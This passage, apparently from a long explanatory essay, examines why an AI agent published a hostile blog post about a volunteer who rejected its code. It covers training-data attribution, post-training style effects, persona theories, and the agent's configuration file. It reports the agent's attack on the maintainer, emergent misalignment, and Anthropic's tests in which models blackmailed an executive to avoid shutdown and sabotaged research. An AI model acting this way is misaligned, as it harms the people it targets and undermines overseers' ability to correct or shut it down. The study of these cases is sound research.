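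The gap almost disappeared for summaries of medical evidence, where 88% of the models' texts and 83% of the human ones contained templates. People already write these summaries to a formula. Angry blog posts may be similarly formulaic, in which case the take-down's stock phrasing would reflect the genre more than the model.

Shaib and colleagues also found that the model learned the templates early. At the first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens of pretraining, it already gave them much higher probabilities than other sequences of the same length. Sometimes it reproduced the structure of a training passage but changed the words, which a search for exact copies would miss. One training passage calls something "shy, redundant" and says it may veer into "the quartiers of irritation". The model called it "timid, recursive" and had it veer into "the quarters of annoyance".

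### Searching the training text for matches

Counting patterns shows what is common overall, but it doesn't connect a particular output to particular documents. The most direct way to do that is to search the training data for text that matches the output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that does this for the OLMo models across all their training data, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

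The tool uses a search engine called infini-gram, which lists every position in the training text and sorts the positions by the text that starts there, as a dictionary sorts words. The places where "Let that sink in" occurs are therefore next to each other, and the size of that block gives the count. The program finds the block by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has left to search, which takes about 42 halvings for 4.6 trillion entries. If a phrase doesn't occur, the entries next to where it would be show how much of its beginning does.

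OLMoTrace then works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the model's output that occur word for word in the training text. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence or line.
2. It keeps the most unusual stretches. To rank them, it multiplies together the overall frequencies of their tokens and prefers the lowest results. It keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of output, which would be 70 for a post of 1,400 tokens.
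3. It retrieves up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the user's request and the model's answer.

The whole search takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length. In one example, a Tolkien-style story contained the sentence "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the same words in fan fiction about hobbits.

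Liu and colleagues warn against treating a retrieved document as a cause of the output. If the fan fiction had never existed, the model might still have written the same sentence, because it was trained on thousands of similar documents.

Exact matching also fails when the wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on computer code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token passages, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked, because each new name broke up the match.

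### Estimating what a document changed

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if a given document had counted for more in training, without retraining the model. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion weights.

The calculation starts with the output. For each weight in the model, it works out how much a small increase in that weight would raise the log probability of the output. This gives a long list of numbers called a gradient, g(output). The same calculation for a training document gives g(document). The estimated influence is then:

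Influence ≈ g(output)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(document)

H describes how sharply the training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values, and H⁻¹ corrects for the loss being more sensitive to some weights than to others. The ᵀ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, after this correction, and adding up the products.

Suppose, in an invented example with only two weights and no correction needed, that a take-down post has the gradient (2, 1). An angry forum post with the gradient (1, 1) has an influence of 2 + 1 = 3, so giving it more weight in training would make the take-down more likely. A bug report with the gradient (1, −2) has an influence of 2 − 2 = 0. A gracious reply to a rejection, with the gradient (−1, 0), has an influence of −2, so giving it more weight would make the take-down less likely.

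For a model with 52 billion weights, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to compute, so Grosse and colleagues used an approximation. They found that influential documents were more abstractly related to the output in larger models. A surprising weakness was that a document's influence fell almost to zero if its key phrases came in the opposite order.

Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, searched 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining data for documents that influenced how models with 7 and 35 billion weights answered factual questions and simple maths problems. The influential documents mostly differed from one factual question to the next. For maths problems of the same type, a document often had a similar influence on several problems, and the most influential documents tended to show how to do the calculation,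 with formulas or code.

If writing a take-down is more like doing a calculation than recalling a fact, the model would draw on many posts that show how to attack somebody, few of them worded like the take-down itself. This would explain how a model can write a fluent attack on a person whom hardly anyone has attacked before. But Ruis and colleagues studied maths, and their results don't show that tone works the same way.

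The method is also disputed. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame errors in approximating H and uncertainty about whether training has converged. Their most serious objection is that a change in the weights doesn't necessarily change behaviour, which would be a problem even if the calculation were exact. Liu and colleagues consider the method too computationally demanding for training data of trillions of tokens, so a search usually covers only a sample and can miss the documents that mattered most.

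### Testing the claim about the take-down post

The Hacker News commenter's remark about the most common style combines a claim about the web with a claim about the model.

The claim about the web is easy to test without the model. Researchers could draw 1,000 blog posts that criticise a named person from an open training corpus and have several readers label each one as a take-down or not, without being told why. The margin of error would be about three percentage points. If only 20% were take-downs, the commenter would be wrong about what is common.

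The agent can't test the claim about its model, because that model is unknown and its training data is probably not public. But researchers could test the same claim on an open model such as OLMo, roughly as follows.

Researchers would first rebuild the agent's situation from the public record, with the soul document, the instruction to blog, the proposed change and Shambaugh's rejection. They would have the model write several thousand posts and count the attacks. Then they would search the training data for posts by people whose work had been rejected, and count the attacks among those. Word matching wouldn't find enough of these posts, so they would need a program that classifies documents by content, with people checking a sample of its decisions.

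Suppose 20% of the human posts were attacks. If about 20% of the model's posts were attacks too, frequency would be a good explanation. If 80% were, most of the hostility would have to come from something else, such as the soul document or later training. Researchers could then change one part of the context at a time, such as by omitting Shambaugh's name, and check whether the model's attack rate moved in the same direction as the rate in the training data.

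A researcher can measure the soul document's effect by removing it, but can't predict that effect from a frequency, because the training text has few if any comparable cases to count.

Even a close match between the two rates would only be a correlation. A stronger test would be to train a second model on the same data without the hostile replies to rejection, and give it the same context. If it attacked much less often, those replies were a cause. If it attacked just as often, it must have learned the behaviour elsewhere, perhaps from fiction or political quarrels. Training two models is expensive, but small ones might be enough for a first attempt.

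None of the studies described here ran this test on hostile blog posts. Liu and colleagues traced a fact, a story and a maths solution, and Shaib and colleagues mostly studied summaries of films, news, books and medical research. OLMo's training data is public, so the first half of the test needs little more than a sample of posts and careful readers.

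## How training after pretraining changes the style

Even a perfect count of angry posts on the web would only describe what a base model, which has only been pretrained, has learned. In post-training, developers make some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely, and the styles they favour may not be common on the web.

### What developers do after pretraining

Supervised fine-tuning works almost exactly like pretraining. Developers collect requests paired with good answers, written by people or by another model, and train the model to predict those answers with the same cross-entropy loss. If the sample answers are cheerful and full of bullet points, the model becomes more likely to write cheerful text with bullet points.

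Kelsey Piper of The Argument typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, an early OpenAI base model that had not gone through this stage, and it continued with "and the first president ever to resign under fire". Once a model has trained on many questions followed by answers, an answer becomes the most likely thing to follow a question.

Preference training uses comparisons. Raters, whom developers pay for the purpose, see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. In the original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network learns to give each answer a score, called the reward, that predicts the raters' picks. The usual formula is:

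P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal rewards mean that raters have a 50% chance of preferring each answer, and a reward higher by 1 means that they prefer that answer 73% of the time. Training then adjusts the language model to write answers with high rewards. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward network and adjusts the language model directly from the pairs of answers that raters compared.

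Reinforcement learning on task success replaces the raters with a check on the result, such as whether a program passes its tests. Suppose a model tries eight times to fix a bug and two of the attempts pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, training raises the probability of each successful attempt with a weight of 0.75 and lowers the probability of each failed attempt with a weight of 0.25.

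The weight applies to every token in an attempt, including remarks that were irrelevant to the tests. So a phrase can become more common because it happened to appear in successful attempts, regardless of how often people use it.

### How a rare style becomes the usual one

A model that chased the reward alone could end up writing strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, and preference training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

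average reward − β × Σ P_new(y | x) × log(P_new(y | x) ÷ P_old(y | x))

Here x is the context, y is a whole answer, and the Σ adds up over all possible answers. The sum measures the drift and is zero if nothing has changed. The setting β controls how much drift costs. The best possible solution has a simple form:

P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) ÷ Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting the formula into the quantity above gives β × log Z(x) minus β times the drift from the formula's own probabilities. The first part is fixed, and the drift can't fall below zero, so no other set of probabilities does better.

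Take an invented example in which 5% of a model's answers are in some style, its reward is 1 higher than that of every other answer, and β is 0.25. The style's probability is multiplied by exp(4), or about 54.6:

P_new = (0.05 × 54.6) ÷ (0.05 × 54.6 + 0.95) = 2.73 ÷ 3.68 ≈ 74%

A style that appeared in one answer out of twenty now appears in about three out of four. A rival style that made up half of the original answers falls to 14%, although nobody penalized it. How often a style appeared in the original text no longer predicts which style will be most common.

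The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Share of the style after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 28% |
| 0.25 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% |

Real training stops short of this optimum, and a network can't adjust the probability of each answer separately, so the formula is only a guide to the direction and possible size of the change. Pretraining still matters because the formula multiplies the old probability of each text, so no reward can make the new model write something the old model would never have written.

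### Why chatbots "delve"

The best-studied case is the use of single words. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024. They excluded words whose rise had an obvious cause, such as "omicron", and kept those that ChatGPT-3.5 also used significantly more than human authors did. This left 21 words, including "delves" and "underscores".

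If ChatGPT were simply following its training text, words such as "delve" should be common somewhere in text of that kind. Juzek and Ward checked scientific preprints, news and Wikipedia, and found that ChatGPT's abstracts used these words at far higher rates than any of them. They also found no support in samples of English from around the world for the popular theory that "delve" came from raters in countries such as Nigeria, though most of those samples had only about a million words.

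Their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), compares two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, the base model and the post-trained "Instruct" model. Both continued the same 9,853 abstracts from the halfway point. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the Instruct model 51.4 times. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors did in the real second halves.

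This is strong evidence that post-training caused the overuse in this model. It doesn't identify which stage was responsible, because the Instruct model had been through both fine-tuning and preference training.

To test whether raters contribute to the overuse of certain words, Juzek and Ward showed people pairs of machine-written abstracts, one with many of the overused words and one with few. They recruited in Africa and Southeast Asia because companies often hire raters in the Global South. Over 4,039 ratings, people preferred the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time. But when that abstract contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, they chose it only 46.6% of the time.

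The 52.4% preference is statistically significant but looks too small to explain the rise of "nuanced". By the raters' formula, it corresponds to a reward advantage of about 0.1. With β at 0.25, this would make the wordier abstracts about 1.5 times as likely relative to the others, whereas "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common. An increase that large would need a β of about 0.02. The comparison is rough, because each pair differed in many words, but it suggests that either training responded much more strongly to reward than in the invented example or something besides raters' taste contributed.

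### Grammar, variety and the taste for the familiar

The differences go beyond vocabulary. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), by Reinhart and colleagues, is useful here because its human texts include blogs. Six models each received about 500 words of each human text and continued it for another 500. A program then counted 66 features of grammar and style.

The post-trained models used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at two to five times the human rate. They used nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction", at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. The base versions of Llama 3 were much closer to human writing, even though only the post-trained models were told to match the style of the text. Larger models were no closer to human writing than smaller ones. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that newer models also use both forms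 more than humans do in nearly every kind of writing it covers.

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison using programs that detect machine-written text. Base models and their post-trained versions continued the same human-written openings. Pangram, one of the more accurate detectors, flagged 9.2% of the base models' texts and 98.5% of the post-trained models'. Detectors are presumably trained mainly on chatbots' output, so they may miss base models' texts simply because few people publish them.

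A second measure doesn't have this problem. Anand and colleagues searched a large collection of text from before 2023 for word-for-word matches. The matches were longest for the human continuations, shorter for the base models', and shortest for the post-trained models'. This held for all five kinds of writing, though the effect was weaker for opinion pieces, the kind closest to the take-down. This order counts against the claim that a post-trained model writes whatever is most common on the web.

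Preference training can also exaggerate what was already common. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters systematically favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises the evidence that raters tend to prefer answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct.

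Suppose that this bias adds a familiarity bonus to the reward, equal to α times the logarithm of the old probability. The formula then implies that, if answers are otherwise equally good, the new probability is proportional to the old one raised to the power 1 + α/β. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature. When α equals β, it is like halving the temperature, which made the most likely word even more dominant in the earlier three-word example.

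So the Hacker News commenter who blamed the most common style could be partly right about a post-trained model. A preference for familiar text would make take-downs even more common if they were already the usual response to a rejection, and rarer if they were unusual.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved the variety of a model's output and DPO reduced it. After the full training, for 40% to 79% of the questions, a model's repeated answers all had the same meaning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the data.

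Post-training also makes models slightly worse at predicting what people do. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected 25.9 million responses from psychology experiments, in which people decided, for example, whether "bunkpunk" is an English word. They measured how much probability each model assigned to the person's actual response. Post-trained models did worse than their base models in almost every comparison.

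The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it is growing. In the Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These experiments measured choices and reading judgements, so they can't explain a prose style. They are, however, a small reason to be cautious about predicting what an agent will do by asking what an offended person would do.

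Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model further trained on human responses from such experiments. This training made it better at predicting how people respond, including on tasks it had not been trained on. Later training can make a model more human-like if human behaviour is the target, but developers of assistants usually have other targets.

### The "Not because" opening

Near the start of the take-down, the agent makes three denials in short sentences that begin with "Not because", then gives its own reason. Many readers now see this pattern of rejecting one description and supplying a stronger one as a sign of machine writing.

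Counts from 2026 give only partial support. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, compared human texts with the output of three Claude models, counting "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and "Not X. Y" per 10,000 words:

| Kind of writing | Human | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
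| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Promotional text | no data | 26.4 |

Only the gaps for speeches and informal answers were statistically significant, and neither would remain so after correcting for the seven tests. The human essays and speeches are also mostly from the nineteenth century.

At the rates in the table, a human essay as long as the take-down would contain about 1.9 of these figures and a model's essay about 2.4. These rates are so close that the opening provides almost no evidence of whether a machine wrote it.

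However, the counting program may have hidden a real difference. Boggia checked an Italian version's hits by hand and found that 82% of those in model text were genuine, but only 17% of those in human text. If the English version made the same errors, the true rates for argument would be about 3 for people and 18 for models, leaving aside any cases it missed, and the figure would be a strong sign of machine writing.

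Frequency is only part of what readers notice. *Not X, but When* (2026) studies the same construction in Mandarin and examines whether the context gives any reason to reject the first alternative. The context gave no such reason in 52.8% of the models' uses, compared with 33.3% of a small sample of 33 human uses. By this standard, the agent's denials have a purpose, because anyone who hears that a project turned down some code will suspect that the code was bad, and the opening answers that suspicion in advance.

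Other studies of style give mixed evidence. In scientific writing, *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) finds that models tend to use more negations and adverbial clauses than people, and a "Not because" sentence contains both. But *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with models had 50% fewer pronouns than essays people wrote themselves, and read as more formal and impersonal. The take-down begins with "I", though a personal blog would favour the first person whatever a model's general habits.

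None of these counts shows where the figure of speech comes from. Boggia attributes it to promotional prose on the web and raters' liking for confident phrasing, but calls this an inference, since the study included no base models. The two causes could easily work together: the model would learn the denials from aggrieved blog posts, then use them more often because raters enjoy a punchy opening.

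### Is it still a next-token predictor?

The Argument calls it misleading to describe today's chatbots as next-token predictors. Piper thinks almost all of their intelligent behaviour comes from the training after pretraining, and that they are better described as machines that interpret a text and identify the response their creators would most approve of. Piper adds that a chatbot will write deliberately surprising text on request, which would be odd if it could only produce the most likely words.

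A reader commented on the article that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage. In the reader's view, fine-tuning only shifts the predictions, and the base model already contained nearly all the information.

Much of this dispute is about the word "predictor". After training on rewards, a model still draws one token at a time, but its probabilities are no longer estimates of frequency. Similarly, a weather forecaster whose bonus depends on cheerful forecasts still announces a chance of rain, but that number is no longer a good guide to the weather.

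The reward formula multiplies the old odds by a factor, just as a hostile sentence multiplied the odds of a take-down in the earlier example. Defenders of the word "predicts" could therefore say that the trained model predicts text from an imaginary collection in which highly rewarded answers are much more common than on the web. This is mathematically sound, but nobody can count the take-downs in an imaginary collection, so saying they are common there only repeats that training made them likely.

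Reinforcement learning on task success moves the model further from ordinary prediction. The score comes at the end, so a token can become more probable because of what tends to happen many steps later. A model may learn to write the command that runs the tests before the one that submits the code because that order leads to better results, even if programmers often do the reverse.

This history gives the choice account some support, since training has selected the model's actions for their consequences. But it doesn't establish that the model has a goal in mind when it acts. A person who always checks the door after locking it may once have had a reason and now does it out of habit.

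### Why training against hostility did not prevent the post

Companies work hard to train their models not to embarrass them, and publicly insulting a volunteer is embarrassing. Outsiders can't tell how much of this training the agent's model had received, but a model with such training could still come to write the post in several ways.

The simplest explanation is that training lowers the probability of an attack without bringing it to zero. Suppose that a base model would attack in 30% of situations like this one, and that attacks have a reward 1 lower than other responses, again with β at 0.25. The formula reduces the rate to about 0.8%. If a thousand agents had their code rejected, about eight would still publish an attack, and people would hear only about those eight.

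The reward r(x, y) also depends on the context x. Raters typically compare replies to a user's request, where the obvious hostile reply would insult the user. A blog post about an absent stranger, written after a long series of commands and search results, is a very different case. If the training included few comparisons like it, the model's behaviour there would depend on how well the model generalised from polite conversation.

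Training may also remove the signs of hostility more effectively than it removes hostility itself. Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people do. "Insecurity, plain and simple" contains no obscenity and has the confident tone that raters reportedly like. A rater who skimmed it might have mistaken it for frank criticism.

Other parts of the training could even have made the attack more likely. Training a model to follow instructions makes it more responsive to whatever is in its operator's files. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks rewards a model for finding another way when its first attempt fails, and a model might treat a closed request like a failed test. This last idea is a guess that a good experiment could disprove.

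The experiment would extend the one proposed earlier for OLMo. Researchers would give the reconstructed context to the base model and to the versions saved after fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and count the attacks at each stage. If the base model attacked often and the later versions only somewhat less, the hostility would have come from the web and persisted despite training against it. If the rate fell after preference training and rose again after reinforcement learning, the training on task success would be the most likely cause.

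## How learned characters and written instructions steer the response

The formula for weighing kinds of document works equally well for kinds of author. A patient writer and a touchy one are likely to continue "my pull request was closed" very differently, so a model that can distinguish them will predict the next sentence better. Several researchers explain chatbots this way. They think a language model learns to reproduce many characters in pretraining, and that a chatbot's behaviour comes mostly from the character it is reproducing. They call a character with stable traits and its own way of writing and acting a persona.

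If they are right, the idea helps explain why the agent attacked as well as why it wrote in that style, because a touchy character acts differently from a patient one.

### Working out who is writing

The people who wrote the training text disagree with one another, so a model can't learn one consistent set of beliefs from it. But a single document usually has one author, and its sentences are consistent with one another. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives the example of a text that starts by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anybody believes this. To continue the text plausibly, a model has to predict what else someone who does believe it would believe.

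Andreas claims that models predicting text sometimes form rough, partial representations of the author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect what the model writes, much as a person's intentions affect what that person writes.

To illustrate this, Andreas made up an encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network on them, without labels showing who wrote each article. A simple program could identify the type of author 98% of the time from the network's internal numbers at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author, 89% of the output matched that type's beliefs.

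Andreas also cites a network that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. One number inside it indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Fixing that number high made the network write praise, and fixing it low made it write complaints.

Both experiments show more than a correlation, because the researchers changed the internal state and the text changed with it. The experiments have limits, though, since a complaint about a pair of trousers is very different from a campaign against a volunteer, and real authors don't fall into three types.

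On this account, the model as a whole has no beliefs of its own. Andreas points out that the encyclopedia network contradicts itself between articles, and that no particular author is fixed when a model starts a text. The author becomes more definite with each token the software draws, much as the tone did in the earlier table of hostile sentences.

### Is anyone behind the character?

"Simulators", a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a model like GPT-3 to the laws of physics. It describes the model as simulating whatever characters the text so far implies. Those characters can have goals, but the model has none, just as gravity has no goal when it makes an apple fall.

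Murray Shanahan and colleagues (2023) describe a chatbot as a role-player that never fully settles on one part and has no true self underneath the role. In their example, a chatbot playing a guessing game claims to have thought of an object but hasn't picked one. If you generate its final answer again, you may get a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

Both accounts date from a time when post-training was lighter than it is now. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, ask how much of the picture survives heavier training. All three work at Anthropic. *The persona selection model*, the copy of their essay on the discussion site LessWrong, sets out the claim in steps:

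1. Pretraining teaches a model a range of possible characters, some more probable than others.
2. Post-training works like evidence about one character, called the Assistant. If a training example shows a certain reply, the characters who would have given that reply become more probable.
3. The result is still a range of characters, so the context and random sampling continue to affect which one appears.
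4. To predict what the system will do, you should ask what the Assistant would do.

Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, calls the Assistant before post-training "pure roleplay" and says the basic picture remains true afterwards. But the essay leaves open whether the character explains everything. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities, each of which implies a somewhat different cause for the take-down.

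| View | What has goals | What would explain the take-down |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters | The traits of the character that the context brought out |
| Router | The characters, plus a simple mechanism that picks among them | Training had rewarded a switch to a pushier character after a setback |
| Actor | A second human-like character who plays the first one | The hidden character's own aims, if it distorts the part |
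| Narrative | Perhaps the story as a whole | A rejection calls for a conflict in the next scene |
| Shoggoth (a tentacled monster from horror fiction) | The network itself, which only pretends to be the Assistant | Goals that no human-like trait would reveal |

Some evidence in the essay counts against the shoggoth, the idea that a hidden agent with its own aims produces the model's responses. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation, it continued them as part of a computer file. A hidden agent might have used the opportunity to pursue its aims.

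Other evidence counts against the view that the model only predicts text. In one test, a user's message promises to flip a coin and give the model a harmless probability problem if it lands heads, or ask for a program for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to complete the user's sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task Claude prefers, whereas its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

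So post-training had changed the model's predictions about a coin someone else was flipping. A defender of the operating-system view can say that the Assistant's traits carried over to the other voices, and a defender of the shoggoth view can say that the network itself acquired the preferences. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence is enough to choose between the less extreme views.

The simplest view seems sufficient to explain the take-down, since nothing in the public record points to a goal that an offended contributor wouldn't have. Whether playing an offended contributor can amount to choosing is a separate question that depends on what counts as a choice.

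### What the soul document adds

In persona terms, the soul document is evidence about who is writing. If such a file more often comes before text by a combative author than before text by anyone else, then reading it should shift the model's predictions towards combative text. The arithmetic is the same as for hostile sentences:

odds with the file = odds without it × P(file | combative author) ÷ P(file | other author)

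In the earlier invented example, the odds were about 3 to 1 for a take-down. If the file is four times as likely with a combative author, the odds rise to 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%.

The factor of four is invented, like the original odds, and its effect depends on the starting probability. The table applies it to probabilities from the earlier examples, including the 0.8% for a model whose developers had trained it to resist attacks.

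| Chance of a take-down without the file | With the file |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 3% |
| 23% | 55% |
| 38% | 71% |
| 75% | 92% |

If the model was well trained, any single agent given a file like this one would still be unlikely to attack. But among a thousand agents whose code had been rejected, the file would raise the number of attacks from about 8 to about 31.

The file also contains lines that make a take-down less likely. Suppose the combative lines alone would multiply the odds of a take-down by 12, and restraining lines such as "Charm over cruelty" would divide them by 3, which together gives the factor of four. Starting from odds of 3 to 1, a file with only the combative lines would produce a take-down 97% of the time, and one with only the restraining lines would do so 50% of the time.

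Most of the file is mild. It has a section on being funny without forcing jokes, an instruction to read the documentation before asking questions, and a wish for a coding agent "you'd actually want to use". Even "Push back when necessary" is advice a manager might give a shy employee.

The line "You're not a chatbot" is also in OpenClaw's default file, so it can't explain why this agent attacked somebody when other OpenClaw agents did not. It could still matter, because it steers the model away from the polite assistant that its developers trained. The changes from the default are better candidates for explaining the difference, such as the demand for strong opinions, with its orders to stop hedging and "Commit to a take". Theahura, the blogger who called the configuration tame, suspects the lines about being a god and championing free speech.

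"Don't stand down" fits the post better than either of those. The full line is an instruction to hold one's ground "If you're right", and the take-down begins by insisting that the code had not been wrong. "Call things out" is less relevant than it sounds, because the text under that heading is about warning someone who is about to do something dumb, not criticising strangers in public.

Each line can also serve as both an instruction and evidence about who wrote it, because post-training teaches models to follow instructions as well as to infer characters. "Don't be an asshole" forbids the post, but it may also make the post more likely, since people who write like that are often blunt programmers who enjoy an argument. The swearing elsewhere in the file supports the same guess about the author. If the model had treated the file purely as a list of orders, it should have written something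 shorter and kinder.

Nobody has published a test that removes this file's lines one at a time. Such a test would need only a list of versions and a few thousand posts from each.

### Training one habit and getting others

The persona account can be tested through training. If it is right, a model that learns one habit should also pick up others that tend to occur in the same sort of person.

The best-known evidence comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained security holes. According to Marks and colleagues, the model then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Misalignment means behaviour that goes against what the developers intended.

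The experiment changed the training examples, and the explanation in terms of character is an inference. A control experiment makes it unlikely that insecure code simply damages a model. When the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the model learned from the same code without becoming broadly malicious. The persona account predicts this difference, because a person who writes insecure code on request is being cooperative, while a person who slips it in unasked may be hostile.

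*The persona selection model* describes later experiments in which Betley's group trained models on harmless material. One model learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if it lived in the nineteenth century, claiming for example that the United States had 38 states. Another learned to answer like the good Terminator of the second film, but behaved like the evil one when a user told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set.

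The Terminator result is the closest parallel to the soul document, because one fact in the context was enough to bring out a different character without any change to the weights. But that model's training had prepared it for something like this switch, and no comparable training is known for the model behind MJ Rathbun. The soul document's mixed signals are also a weaker cue than a famous film.

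A model can also learn a character from descriptions, without any examples of the behaviour. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German. What people write about AI may therefore affect how AI behaves.

### The blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic tested what models would do if they learned that somebody was about to shut them down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the best-known scenario. An AI system monitoring the email of a fictional company, Summit Bridge, reads that an executive named Kyle Johnson plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair.

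Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The study gave sixteen models a goal and access to email, but left them very little room for other solutions. The percentages therefore don't measure how often models would resort to blackmail in ordinary use, where Anthropic says it has not seen this happen.

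The similar rates across companies suggest a shared cause. It could be the web text these models were all trained on. It could also be the scenario they were all given, which includes a compromising email that thriller readers would expect to be used for blackmail.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have rewarded it by accident, or it might have spread from training on other tasks. The third possibility was that safety training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

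They settled mainly on the last explanation. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its training against harmful behaviour consisted of conversations without any of the tools an agent uses. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, adds that a scaled-down rerun of this training on a smaller model reduced the misconduct only slightly and soon stopped helping. For one family of models, this supports the earlier suggestion that politeness learned in chats may not carry over to an agent's work.

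In a related test, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, and changed only the name of the AI in the story. The model behaved much better when the AI was called Claude than under a randomly chosen name, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. They infer that a different name detaches the model from the character that safety training had shaped.

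Operators often rename their agents, and this one was called MJ Rathbun. If the model behind it responded to names as Claude Sonnet 4 did, the name alone could have made an attack somewhat more likely. That is speculation, because the model may have come from another company or from a later generation with better training.

### Did stories about evil AI cause the blackmail?

Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a post on X in which Anthropic says "We believe" the original source of the blackmail threats was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The technical report is also tentative, saying that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction.

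The experiments support part of this claim. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of new stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it ordinary chat training. The stories weren't about blackmail or the other tests. This model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without the stories. Training on a larger collection that combined stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

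Kutasov and colleagues added good stories but did not remove the bad ones. Good stories could help even if the model had learned blackmail from spy novels and office dramas with only human characters. The researchers also say they don't know which features of the stories mattered. They wrote many of them to show good mental health, but any stories about kind AIs might have worked.

Marks and colleagues cite a more direct test, a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues that added descriptions of AI behaviour to a model's pretraining data. Even after post-training, the assistant behaved worse if the added descriptions were of AIs behaving badly, and better if they were of AIs behaving well. The study doesn't show how much of the blackmail by Claude Opus 4 came from such text, because nobody has retrained that model without the stories about misbehaving AI.

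Sometimes the source of a learned character is obvious. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with the thought that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal, and let the model finish. The model wrote that its goal was making paperclips, the standard example in stories and essays about AI takeover. Anthropic had no reason to train for this goal, and the researchers think it extremely unlikely that Anthropic's training produced it by accident.

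The rest of *Teaching Claude Why* concerns the cure. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime:

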